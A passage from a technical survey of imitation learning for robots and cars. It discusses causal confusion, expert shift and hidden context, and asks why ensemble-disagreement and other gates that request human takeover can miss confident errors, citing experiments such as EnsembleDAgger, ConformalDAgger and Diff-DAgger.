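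Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. They used six simulated robots, with learners that saw joint positions at the current and previous time steps. In all six, the learner's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the squared error was 0.0011 for the learner and 0.0086 for the expert. Learners that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. Some learners controlling HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner from the EnsembleDAgger experiments, never moved from their resting position.

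Leaving out history can also hurt performance. The HalfCheetah learner averaged a reward of −38 with only the current joint positions and 820 with the previous ones as well, against 1,336 for the expert. The history contained the velocities the robot needed, but also the previous action, which misled it.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a problem similar to the copycat problem that occurs even when the policy receives no history. Their policies received one camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left". The demonstrations came from a program with full knowledge of CARLA, a driving simulator. In such data, a stopped car nearly always remains stopped in the next frame, so zero speed predicts zero throttle. The resulting policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again.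 Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and they counted it whenever a run timed out after the car had stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds.

The share of episodes lost to inertia rose as the training set grew from 2 hours of driving to 100. In the published breakdown of failures, the effect is clearest in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic. There, policies trained on 10 hours completed 91% of their routes and timed out on 4%, while policies trained on 100 hours completed 55% and timed out on 42%. Timeouts can have other causes, and they did not increase in every condition. In the same empty town under familiar weather, they fell from 13% to 8%. Still, the results show that errors can grow with more data in some conditions, even if a designer expects uncertainty to shrink.

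### An arm that never leaves its rest pose

These studies are from 2019 and 2020, and their networks are small by current standards. Cowling found something similar on a real robot in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (30 October 2026). Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from large pretrained models. The main analysis covers 930 runs on the arm.

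The most common failure was that the arm never moved. This happened in 96% of the runs with Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings and in 47% of the runs with SmolVLA. It never happened with ACT or π0.5. This failure did not show up in the error on held-out demonstrations. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest held-out action error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. That ranking is partly an artefact, because Cowling measured each policy's error over a different number of future steps. Every held-out recording comes from a demonstrator who did move, so it contains no example of an arm that has failed to start. The closest match is the short idle period at the beginning, when holding still is correct.

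Cowling says only that the mechanism resembles the inertia problem in Codevilla's cars, and the evidence supports about that much. Cutting the idle stretch out of the training recordings reduced the share of Diffusion Policy runs that never started from 96% to 9%. In a matched comparison, successes rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. One would expect this if the policy had learned that an arm at rest stays at rest.

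But the room was also dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. In brighter light, the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2 of 50, so the unfamiliar lighting caused some of the failures. The idle footage alone can't explain the failures, because ACT and π0.5 learned from the same demonstrations and always started. These results come from one author, who tested one arm on one task.

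### What a gate would register at a green light

Suppose a car with an ensemble-variance gate is waiting at a red light, and the light turns green. Some ensemble members may have learned to base their decisions on the light, and others on the car's speed.

| Situation | In the recordings | Members using speed | Members using the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at red | very common | stay | stay |
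| Moving through green | very common | drive | drive |
| Stopped at green | a few frames per stop | stay | drive |

Only the last row separates the two rules, and it contributes very little to training. If the expert waits for 30 seconds and the recorder stores ten frames a second, the speed rule is right on about 300 frames and wrong on one or two. The average loss is low, so training has little left to correct.

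If all the members use speed, they all predict that the car should stay where it is, so their variance is close to zero and the gate doesn't request a takeover. The car doesn't move, so the next frame looks almost the same and produces the same result. An error that affected one frame in 300 of the recordings now affects every frame until somebody intervenes. Because the car is stationary, it doesn't drift into unfamiliar surroundings where the members might start to disagree, as it might if the learner steered badly. Keller and colleagues' coverage score would probably stay low as well if the policy's internal representation barely encodes the colour of the light. A simple timer would catch this failure, but the designer would have to know about the failure beforehand to add one.

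This account of the gate is an inference, because Codevilla and colleagues did not measure uncertainty for each frame and Cowling did not measure it at all. Their results give some reason to doubt that all ensemble members would use the same cue. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their random training seed. One crashed into other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop even when there was no threat. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, and the four copies left the rest pose in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1%. An ensemble of those four might well have disagreed about whether to move. Diffusion Policy almost never started moving, so its copies would more likely all have predicted staying still.

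If a single training run learns the wrong cue with probability q, all M ensemble members learn it with probability qᴹ, because runs with separate random seeds are independent for a fixed set of recordings. With five members, this is about 3% if q is 0.5, 59% if q is 0.9 and 95% if q is 0.99. Separate training runs therefore protect against a cue that a run is about as likely to avoid as to learn, but hardly at all when the cue is so convenient that nearly every run adopts it.

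The gate can detect the error when the ensemble members disagree. If 1 means "stay" and 0 means "drive", the variance of their outputs at the green light is p(1 − p), where p is the share of members that use speed. The variance is 0.16 if four of the five members use speed and 0 if all five do. It is also 0 if none do, but then the ensemble is right. A larger ensemble is more likely to contain a member that differs from the rest, but a single such member produces less variance. One in ten gives 0.09, which a threshold set for five members might miss.

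The problem appears only when the cue and the cause stop occurring together. In the first two rows of the table they still do, so all members agree whichever cue they use. A designer who sets the threshold on ordinary driving, or checks the ensemble on held-out recordings, will see the same low variance whether or not the ensemble has learned about traffic lights.

### Queries that separate one cue from another

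De Haan and colleagues' remedy relies on disagreement among policies that cannot all use the same cue. They train a single network to act on any subset of the input variables. For each training example, they keep a random subset, set the other inputs to zero and give the network a list of the inputs kept. The trained network contains a policy for every subset, including one that receives both the brake light and the pedestrian, one that receives only the light and one that receives only the pedestrian. They must then find the right subset among the 2ⁿ that n variables allow.

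If an expert is available, the search goes as follows:

1. Run a mixture of the subset policies and store the states they reach.
2. Score each state by how far the individual policies' action probabilities are from the mixture's. The score is E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))], where G is a subset and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in the states with the highest scores.
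4. Draw a subset and measure how well its policy matches the expert's answers. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each variable helps, use it to draw more promising subsets, and repeat.
5. Keep the subset that the regression rates most probable.

When no expert can answer questions, the program can run trials instead. It draws a subset of the variables, runs the policy for that subset for a whole episode, records the total reward and updates the same kind of regression. The regression makes the search feasible, because the hopping robot's 14 variables give 16,384 subsets and the 30 variables of a compressed Pong image give about a billion.

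Running trials worked better. After tens of episodes on MountainCar and the hopping robot, it brought the reward close to that of a learner without the misleading input, and de Haan and colleagues checked that it had found the true causes. It also removed the effect of the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Expert queries closed part of the gap on the two simpler tasks, MountainCar and the hopping robot, with far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds on the first and tens of thousands on the second to reach similar rewards. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

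The method also needs each variable to be a separate input. When de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each mixed causes with the nuisance variable, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). For Atari, they first had to train another network to break the image into parts, because an image doesn't list its causes separately.

This is the clearest evidence here that choosing questions by where policies disagree can expose a wrong cue, but the result depends on how the disagreement arises. Members of an ordinary ensemble all receive the brake light as an input and may all rely on it. Some of the subset policies do not receive it, so the policies are bound to disagree in states where the light misleads.

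### Whether an ordinary ensemble can find the exceptions

In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in which every member has access to all the information. Offline reinforcement learning also trains on a fixed set of recordings, but these include rewards, and the networks estimate how much reward each action will bring. Gupta and colleagues trained several such networks in parallel and sampled training examples in proportion to the variance of the networks' estimates, rather than uniformly, so that examples on which the networks disagreed came up more often.

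One of their tests resembles the stopped car. In a small grid world, a vehicle has to obey a traffic light while queuing behind other vehicles. A tile in the corner turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front is stationary, like a brake light. Following the tile alone gives the best action in 98% of the data. With uniform sampling, the tile quadrupled the number of training steps needed to reach a good policy. With variance-based sampling, it caused almost no delay.

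In one maze, the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 episodes and in a random place in only 200. Sampling by uncertainty matched the best result of uniform sampling in half the steps, though both ended at similar rewards. In the racing game Enduro, with the previous action drawn on the screen, sampling by uncertainty raised the best reward by about 40%. Choosing examples by the variance of an ensemble of ten networks also made an ensemble of three learn faster, while choosing them by the variance of the ensemble of three made the ensemble of ten learn more slowly.

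So uncertainty can direct training towards examples that contradict a false link, and a better estimate of uncertainty does this faster. But Gupta and colleagues had advantages that a gate lacks. Their data already contained the exceptions, about 2% of examples in the grid world, and each had a recorded outcome, so nobody had to ask an expert. They also drew examples in proportion to variance, so any example with nonzero variance could be selected, whereas a gate never triggers a takeover request for a state that scores below its threshold.

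Their other sampling rule favoured examples where the networks predicted the recorded reward and next state badly. It also beat uniform sampling, although its results in the grid world varied a lot between random seeds. Like EnsembleDAgger's deviation rule, it can pick out an error that all the networks share, but only because there is a record to compare their predictions with.

An ensemble's queries can therefore reduce causal confusion only if the learner reaches states where the cue misleads and some members respond differently from the rest in those states. The car at the green light reaches such a state on its own. Whether the members disagree there depends on q. If the recordings contain no exceptions, training gives no reason to prefer the true cause, and the members of an ordinary ensemble differ only by chance. For that situation, Gupta and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2022),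 who deliberately train an ensemble of diverse policies and then use validation data to choose among them.

### Removing the cue during training

Other remedies leave the gate unchanged and aim to keep the learner from adopting the cue. If the designer knows what the cue is, training can work against it directly. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the learner's internal features and the next action, and they penalise features that let it succeed. Giving this network the next action leaves the learner free to keep whatever the two actions have in common. Together with a limit on how much information the features carry, this penalty raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. It nearly closed the gap for HalfCheetah (1,250 against the expert's 1,336), but a simulated humanoid improved only from 565 to 671,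 while the expert earned 4,963.

The hopping robot is another case where held-out error was misleading. With the second network but no limit on information, the learner's error on held-out demonstrations was more than ten times that of plain cloning, yet its reward was more than twice as high.

Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would learn visual signs of whether the car should be moving. In the unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic the rate rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still failed to set off.

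A designer who doesn't know which cue is misleading can still make it harder for the learner to depend on any single object. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) noticed that a Pong policy trained on ordinary images did badly once they hid the score display, while one trained with the score hidden could play with it shown or hidden. Their method, OREO, groups the parts of an image that look alike and hides whole groups at random during training. They tested it on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. It raised the mean score from 73% to 106% and the median from 44% to 51%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play.

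*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's gaze to supply the missing information. An eye tracker records where the expert looks during the demonstrations, and training then rewards the network for being most active in the same regions of the image. This assumes that experts look at what they respond to and ignore distractions, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. On 15 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, the method beat plain behavioural cloning by 27% on average, compared with 11% for OREO, and combining it with another gaze-based technique raised its improvement to 33%. In 11 of the 15 games, though, the gaze-trained learner still scored lower than plain cloning did without the previous action on the screen. In CARLA, the method improved the driving score by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

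Gaze helps when the misleading cue is in a part of the screen that the expert doesn't look at. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design the method for the copycat problem, where the cue lies in the sequence of observations. A car's own speed, when given to the policy as a number, has no location on the screen either. A designer would normally apply the same remedy to every member of an ensemble, so the members would lose one shared cue but could still agree by relying on another that the remedy doesn't address.

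## When the right action changes but the observation does not

Even a learner that responds to the right features of a scene can become wrong if the correct action changes. Suppose a robot has learned to put a cup on the left side of a table, and its owner now wants the cup on the right. The table looks the same and the arm starts from the same position, but the correct action is different. This is expert shift, a change in what the expert would do in the same observed state. A gate has trouble detecting it because the inputs to its signal have not changed.

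### Why the signal stays the same

A signal such as ensemble disagreement does not depend on what the expert would do now. If the distribution of observations stays the same, so does the distribution of the signal, and a fixed threshold triggers takeover requests at the same rate after the right action changes as it did before.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues, for monitoring in general, that any statistic computed from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, however much the correct outputs change. A better ensemble or a better measure of distance from the demonstrations doesn't remove this limitation.

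The argument fails if the observations change too. As *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out, a monitor without labels can still detect a change that also affects the inputs. An owner who wants the cup elsewhere may also have rearranged the table. Once the expert takes over and moves the arm towards the new goal, the arm reaches positions that were rare in the demonstrations. Expert shift is therefore hardest to detect while the learner acts alone in unchanged surroundings.

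### A cup with a new destination

In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot arm placing a cup. The learner's input was twelve numbers giving the arm's position and gripper state over the last three time steps. None of them indicated where the expert wanted the cup. They trained the learner on ten demonstrations with one goal, then ran 15 episodes of two attempts each, retraining it after each episode. At episode 5, the expert switched to another goal.

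Zhao and colleagues compared their method, ConformalDAgger, with several gates, including a version of EnsembleDAgger that combined the disagreement of three networks with a risk predictor. In the main experiments, the expert also supplied actions unprompted, with a probability of 20% at every step. They measured miscoverage, their term for how often the expert's action fell outside an interval around the learner's action. For EnsembleDAgger, the interval extended three standard deviations of the ensemble's outputs.

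When the goal changed, EnsembleDAgger's miscoverage reached 1.0, so the expert's action was outside the interval almost every time. Yet the expert acted in only about 30% of the episode, and would have acted in 20% without any requests. ConformalDAgger's miscoverage peaked at 0.4, and the expert acted in about 60% of the episode. If requests and unprompted actions are independent, as Zhao and colleagues assume, EnsembleDAgger requested help at about one step in eight and ConformalDAgger at about one in two. By the end, miscoverage was about 0.4 for EnsembleDAgger and 0.2 for ConformalDAgger, and ConformalDAgger's retrained policy was closer to the expert's.

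Miscoverage differs from the miss rate because an action can fall outside a narrow interval and still be acceptable. An interval of three standard deviations across three networks is also crude. But a rise from 20% to 30% is small when the learner is heading for the wrong place.

The result depends on the threshold. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds so that every method made few requests before the shift. When they halved EnsembleDAgger's disagreement threshold, it responded to the shift, but the expert then had to answer at 70–80% of steps from the first episode. At that rate, the expert's answers reveal the new goal almost regardless of which steps the gate selects.

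Two control conditions help identify the cause. When the expert's goal stayed the same, all the methods made few requests and performed similarly. When Zhao and colleagues kept the goal but moved the arm's starting position, EnsembleDAgger and ConformalDAgger again performed about equally well. So EnsembleDAgger handled an unfamiliar position but did much worse when the position was familiar and the goal was new.

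In another condition, the goal moved in three stages, at episodes 5, 8 and 11. The two methods requested similar amounts of help at the first and last moves, and ConformalDAgger requested more at the middle one. The ensemble therefore doesn't miss every shift. After the single large shift, LazyDAgger requested more help than ConformalDAgger. LazyDAgger uses a risk predictor to request a takeover and returns control only once the learner's and expert's actions are close.

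Zhao and colleagues then tested a real robot arm that wiped a pen line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The learner was a diffusion policy trained on 50 demonstrations of wiping in a straight line. In 25 further runs, the human operator either kept wiping straight or switched to a zigzag. When the operator switched, ConformalDAgger's requests added up to about 35 time steps of human control, while those of the ensemble method and SafeDAgger rose only slightly. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger policy produced a more distinct zigzag than the policies from the other two methods.

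Zhao and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations varied little while the sponge was touching the board, so the ensemble signal was low where the operator had changed technique. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Their "ensemble" was also three samples from one diffusion policy, a weaker source of disagreement than three separately trained policies.

### How expert answers widen the interval

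ConformalDAgger can respond to expert shift because its signal includes the expert's recent answers. It places an interval around the learner's proposed action and requests a takeover when the interval becomes too wide. The rule that sets the width, intermittent quantile tracking, is

q ← q + (γ/p)(err − α)·obs

The variable q is the distance from the learner's action to the edge of the interval. The variable obs is 1 if the expert supplied an action at this step and 0 otherwise, and err is 1 if that action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The parameter α is the target share of expert actions outside the interval, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving an expert action at this step. Dividing by p gives more weight to expert actions that were less likely to be received. At p = 0.2, each one counts as five.

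Take a single number as the action, with q = 0.01, γ = 0.002, p = 0.2 and α = 0.1. (The actual method keeps separate values of q for the two sides and for each component of the action.) If the expert's action is 0.03 away from the learner's, it lies outside the interval, so err = 1 and

q = 0.01 + (0.002/0.2)(1 − 0.1) = 0.019.

If the expert's action had been inside, q would have fallen to 0.009. An outside answer therefore raises q nine times as much as an inside answer lowers it, so q settles where about one answer in ten falls outside.

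If the expert's next two answers are also 0.03 away, q rises to 0.028 and then 0.037. The interval is then 0.074 wide, so a gate with a threshold of 0.06 requests a takeover. When the expert answers at a random 20% of steps, three answers take 15 steps on average. Zhao and colleagues reset q at the start of each episode, so this delay can recur in every episode until retraining has corrected the learner.

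The learner's current observation also affects only the interval's centre, which is the learner's action, and not its width. The gate therefore requests help after a run of surprising answers, not because the present state is especially risky. This works well for a new goal, which makes many successive actions wrong, but poorly for an isolated confident error, because a long series of correct actions will have kept the interval narrow.

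### What the coverage guarantee requires

Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run share of expert actions outside the interval approaches α for any sequence of observations and expert actions. With a constant step size and a constant p, their bound on the gap after T steps is

B/(γT) + 1/(pT)

where B is the largest possible distance between the two actions. With B = 0.1 and the other numbers above, this comes to 55/T. After 100 steps the bound is 0.55, which says very little, while after 10,000 steps it is 0.0055. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots run for a finite time and rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful in practice.

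The bound holds only on average over which steps happen to receive an answer. In a run with no answers, q never changes, and every expert action could be outside the interval. The proof also assumes that, given the observation, the expert is equally likely to answer whether or not the learner is wrong. A person who intervenes mainly after noticing an error would violate this assumption, although the resulting bias would tend to make the interval too wide.

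The guarantee also requires p to be greater than zero. Suppose the expert acts only on request and the interval starts below the threshold. The gate makes no request, so no answer arrives and q does not change. This can repeat forever while the learner heads for the old goal. The unprompted 20% breaks this loop. On the real arm, the interface produced it by prompting the operator at random, so these prompts were audit queries, which are requests made regardless of the gate's signal.

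Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, use such random questions as the only source of answers. At each step their system either outputs a set of possible answers or asks for the right one, and it never finds out whether an output set was correct. It asks with a fixed probability, which their theory sets at T^(−1/3) for a run of T steps, or 10% for 1,000 steps and 1% for a million. The expected share of steps with a correct set then falls short of a chosen target by at most an amount proportional to T^(−1/3). They also prove that adjusting the rate to the current input or past answers cannot improve this guarantee on worst-case sequences. On easier data, a well-chosen signal may still reduce the number of questions.

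Both guarantees concern the set or interval, but a robot has to choose one action. An interval can contain the expert's action while the action at its centre is unacceptable. If the interval is also narrower than the gate's threshold, the learner makes a confident error that counts as correct coverage. With α = 0.1, the 10% of expert actions that fall outside the set or interval could all come from the same dangerous situation.

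### When only the expert has the information

The same observation can also call for different actions when the expert hasn't changed. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver hears car horns, but the recordings contain only images. The horn is hidden context because the expert acts on it but the learner cannot sense it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) notes that robotics researchers often create this gap deliberately by training an expert policy in simulation with information the learner won't have.

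Suppose the expert brakes fully (1) when a horn sounds and not at all (0) otherwise. A horn sounded in half of the recordings, which are identical in everything the network observes. A network trained on them to minimise squared error will output about 0.5. Every member of an ensemble will do the same, so they will agree on half-braking, which the expert never does.

Giving the learner a history can help if the context lasts long enough for later observations to reveal it. For example, lifting an object may reveal its weight. But the history also contains the learner's own actions. In the demonstrations, an action was evidence about the context because the expert knew the context when choosing it. The learner's own actions carry no such information, but training only on demonstrations doesn't teach the learner to treat them differently from the expert's.

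*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting mistake self-delusion. Its simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the recordings an opened box always contains the prize. A learner that hasn't been told picks a box at random. If it then applies the pattern from the recordings to its own choice, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is one half.

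### How failure can increase confidence

Repeated choices make this worse. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with five levers, where one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The learner doesn't know, so it starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best.

Suppose the learner pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each lever by the probabilities of the pull and the failure. Lever 3 gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and each other lever gets 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The learner's belief in lever 3 therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.03/(0.03 + 4 × 0.015), or one third, even though the pull failed.

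The correct calculation treats the pull as an intervention and leaves out the 0.6 and the 0.1. The weights are then 0.05 and 0.15, and the belief in lever 3 falls to 0.05/0.65, or one thirteenth. Further failures on the same lever widen the gap:

| Failed pulls of lever 3 | Belief in lever 3, own pulls counted as evidence | Belief in lever 3, only outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
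| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Each pull makes lever 3 six times as likely relative to any other lever, and each failure makes it a third as likely, so its relative odds double with each failed pull. A more reliable expert makes this worse, because the learner treats each pull as stronger evidence.

A gate that measured the learner's uncertainty about the context would be most likely to request help before the first pull. Each failed pull would then lower the measured uncertainty. An ensemble would probably not help, because its members would all make the same mistake.

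Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each calculation. In one run with the faulty calculation, the learner pulled a wrong lever 19 times although it won only five times in total. Another run settled on the best lever, and the third mostly repeated a wrong one. With the correct calculation, all three runs ended up mostly on the best lever. Three runs can only illustrate the effect, but Swamy and colleagues ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps in a similar five-lever game for each of many combinations of expert reliability and feedback noise. In some combinations, the learner that counted its own actions as evidence repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right only a fifth of the time. In others it matched the expert, and a small change in either setting could switch it from one outcome to the other. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert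 whenever the feedback carried any information.

Swamy and colleagues found a related pattern in simulated running robots. The expert knew a target speed that changed from episode to episode. One learner saw only whether it was running above or below the target, and another was told the target after 200 steps. Adding the last five time steps to the input made behavioural cloning worse on average. DAgger did not decline sharply with this history, and its predictions of the expert's actions eventually became more accurate with it than without it. These results come from four training runs per method. The results also resemble the copycat problem, and repeated actions alone are not enough to tell which of the two mechanisms produced them.

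### Why the learner needs answers after its own mistakes

DAgger helps here because the expert chooses the correct action in situations that the learner's own actions produced. If the learner pulls lever 3 and the expert, who knows the context, says to pull lever 1, the training data include a case in which the previous pull was not evidence for lever 3. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained this way can match the expert's average performance in the long run if the history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. With cloning from demonstrations alone, early errors can keep lowering the learner's performance for the rest of the run.

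More demonstrations don't remove the problem. Ortega and colleagues argue that even recordings of every possible sequence of actions and observations would not be enough without further assumptions about the hidden context, because the expert's knowledge influenced every recorded action. They also note that the effect is small when the observations make the context clear. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), however, argues that a model can learn most of a task from demonstrations and then lose the delusion with comparatively little training on the correct distribution.

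A gated learner may never get those corrective answers, because the signal that triggers a request falls as the learner becomes confident in the wrong lever. It gets them only if it makes a request early in the run or the expert intervenes without one.

A learner can detect some hidden context before it acts. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict pairs of expert responses to the same situation. If seeing one response helps the model predict the other, the experts must share information that the model lacks. In a test on a simulated frozen lake, the experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, while the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, ordinary imitation would have crossed at random. The paired method instead rejected the possibly unsafe crossings and took a safe path, and it still crossed the lake when the patch was visible.

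This works because two experts facing the same lake avoid the same patch, so the demonstrations contain evidence of the hidden information. If an owner changes the cup's destination after training, the learner can only find out from a new answer, because the demonstrations came before the change.

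## Other warning signals and the failures they miss

Gates that use signals other than ensemble disagreement can catch failures that an ensemble misses because its members agree, but each of these signals stays low during a different set of failures.

### Predicting deviation, failure or intervention

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in 2016, trains a classifier to predict whether the learner's action a(s) is too far from the expert's action a*(s). In states that the expert has labelled, the training label is

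y(s) = 1 if ‖a(s) − a*(s)‖² > δ, and 0 otherwise

and the gate requests a takeover where the classifier predicts 1. This is EnsembleDAgger's deviation rule with a prediction in place of a measurement, so it can run after the expert has left. In states unlike the labelled ones, however, the prediction may be wrong, and a fixed δ still ignores how much a deviation matters.

ThriftyDAgger predicts the outcome of the task instead. Alongside their ensemble, Hoque and colleagues train a function Q(s, a) to estimate the discounted probability that the learner will reach the goal after taking action a in state s. The gate requests a takeover when the estimated risk, 1 − Q(s, a(s)), exceeds a threshold. The training target for Q is 1 at a goal state and γQ(s′, a(s′)) everywhere else, where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

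This estimate can respond to a mistake that every ensemble member makes, if similar mistakes led to failure in the training runs. But it needs a record of which states count as success. After an expert shift, it would still count a cup on the left as a success until somebody changed that record. Q also averages over differences that the state doesn't capture. If an arm leaves its rest pose and finishes the task in nine runs out of ten, and never moves in the tenth, Q at the rest pose is about 0.9 (ignoring the discount) in all ten.

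AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), the method Cai and colleagues propose, imitates a human supervisor's decisions to intervene. It starts with some human-gated runs and stores the states in which the human had control. It then trains a function Q_I(s, a) to be −1 for the human's action and +1 for the learner's action if the two differ by more than a tolerance:

loss = E[(Q_I(s, a*) + 1)²] + E[f · (Q_I(s, a) − 1)²]

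Here a* is the human's action, a is the learner's, and f is 1 if they differ by more than the tolerance and 0 otherwise. A second loss pulls each state's value towards the discounted value of the next, so that the gate can request help before a mistake rather than during it. Cai and colleagues argue that action variance shrinks in frequently visited states even if the learner still acts differently from the human there, whereas their loss keeps pushing Q_I towards +1 as long as the difference persists.

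That argument applies only to the stored states, because both averages in the loss are taken over them. A state in which the human never had control provides neither kind of label, so Q_I has to generalise to it from the stored states. A confident error that nobody corrected in the early runs is therefore missing from the data used to train the gate. Requests become rarer as the learner comes to match the human in the stored states, even if its behaviour in other states hasn't improved.

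Cai and colleagues motivate AIM with a driving trace in which action variance stayed low as the car in front turned. But the published curves are running averages over 20 steps. A one-step spike would appear at a twentieth of its height, so the raw variance could have crossed the threshold briefly.

### How a predictor comes to share the learner's error

A risk predictor learns from past failures, and some kinds of failure may be rare. Li and colleagues, for example, trained two failure detectors on 50 runs per task. If a kind of failure occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that 50 runs contain no example of it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The predictor may still flag that failure if it resembles the others, but training doesn't guarantee this. Collecting more failures is costly and sometimes dangerous, and old examples become less relevant when the policy changes. Li and colleagues left three methods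 out of their real-robot tests because each would have needed new runs after every policy update and because calibration on 20 runs was highly unstable.

More examples don't help if the predictor cannot tell the relevant situations apart. SAFE-LSTM, one of the detectors Li and colleagues tested, takes the policy's own final-layer features as input. When a predictor estimates risk from the same features the policy uses to compute its action, two scenes that produce the same features get the same action and the same risk estimate.

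The car that stays still at a green light does so because it has learned to rely on its speed. If the colour of the light barely affects its features, and the recordings contain 300 stopped frames at red for every one at green, the best estimate of the error probability for a stopped car is 1/301, or about 0.3%. The predictor gives this estimate at both red and green lights. It is perfectly calibrated on the recordings, but the estimate is too low for any sensible threshold to trigger a takeover request.

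Training on the learner's own runs would raise the estimate for stops at green, since the car may sit there for minutes, but it would also raise it for correct stops at red. The gate would either miss the failure or produce a false alarm at each red light. A separate network given the camera image could avoid this, though it could not detect hidden context such as the car horn.

### A policy that scores its own action

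Diff-DAgger, by Lee, Kang and Kuo, needs no examples of failure. Its policy is a diffusion model, which learns to recover expert actions from versions with added noise. At run time the policy first proposes an action a. The gate then adds random noise ε to it, has the network predict that noise, and measures the error:

u(s, a) = average over k and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(aₖ, k, s)‖²

Here aₖ is the proposed action with noise of strength k added, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The loss should be low if the action is typical of what the policy learned for that observation, and high if the policy is in a state its training did not prepare it for.

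But the loss is computed on the policy's own action, and the formula doesn't include the expert's action. A policy that has firmly learned to hold still at a green light should easily recover "hold still" from noisy versions of that action, so its loss should be low. The signal detects a poor fit between the policy and its own proposed action, so it can miss errors that the policy has learned well.

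### Erratic failures and steady ones

Many recent robot policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a robot keeps changing its plan for the same future moments, it is probably failing or about to fail. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses this idea in a monitor called Sentinel. One part, STAC, samples many plans at each decision and measures how much their distribution differs from the previous decision's for the steps that both sets of plans cover.

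Agia distinguishes erratic failures, which STAC targets, from task-progression failures, in which the robot acts consistently but doesn't get the task done. A robot can smoothly put down the wrong object without changing its plan, so checking plan consistency alone misses this kind of failure. To catch these failures, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model (a large model that takes both images and text) to answer questions about a video of the robot.

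Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, propose a cheaper consistency check that compares just one old plan with one new one. For each coordinate of the gripper's position, it calculates

c = (mean |old − new|) / max(range of new, v_min)

over the shared steps, and averages the three coordinates. The small constant v_min keeps sensor noise from inflating the score of a nearly stationary robot. Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 30, 31 and 32 cm and the new plan puts it at 26, 27 and 28 cm. The mean difference is 4 cm and the new plan's range is 2 cm, so c = 2 for that coordinate.

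If the arm plans to stay where it is twice in a row, c = 0, even if it should be moving. The score is also 0 if the arm keeps reaching for an empty spot and each plan continues the one before. The check is also slow, because Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score to allow for the replanning that sometimes happens in successful runs. They give 90% of the weight to the score's previous smoothed value and 10% to the new one. After a sudden and lasting jump, the smoothed score takes seven plans to cover half the distance, which is 70 actions at ten actions per plan.

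Their second signal measures distance from the training features. For each position i in the planned sequence, the policy computes a set of features fᵢ just before it outputs the action. The score is

d = maxᵢ (fᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ(Σᵢ + λI)⁻¹(fᵢ − μᵢ)

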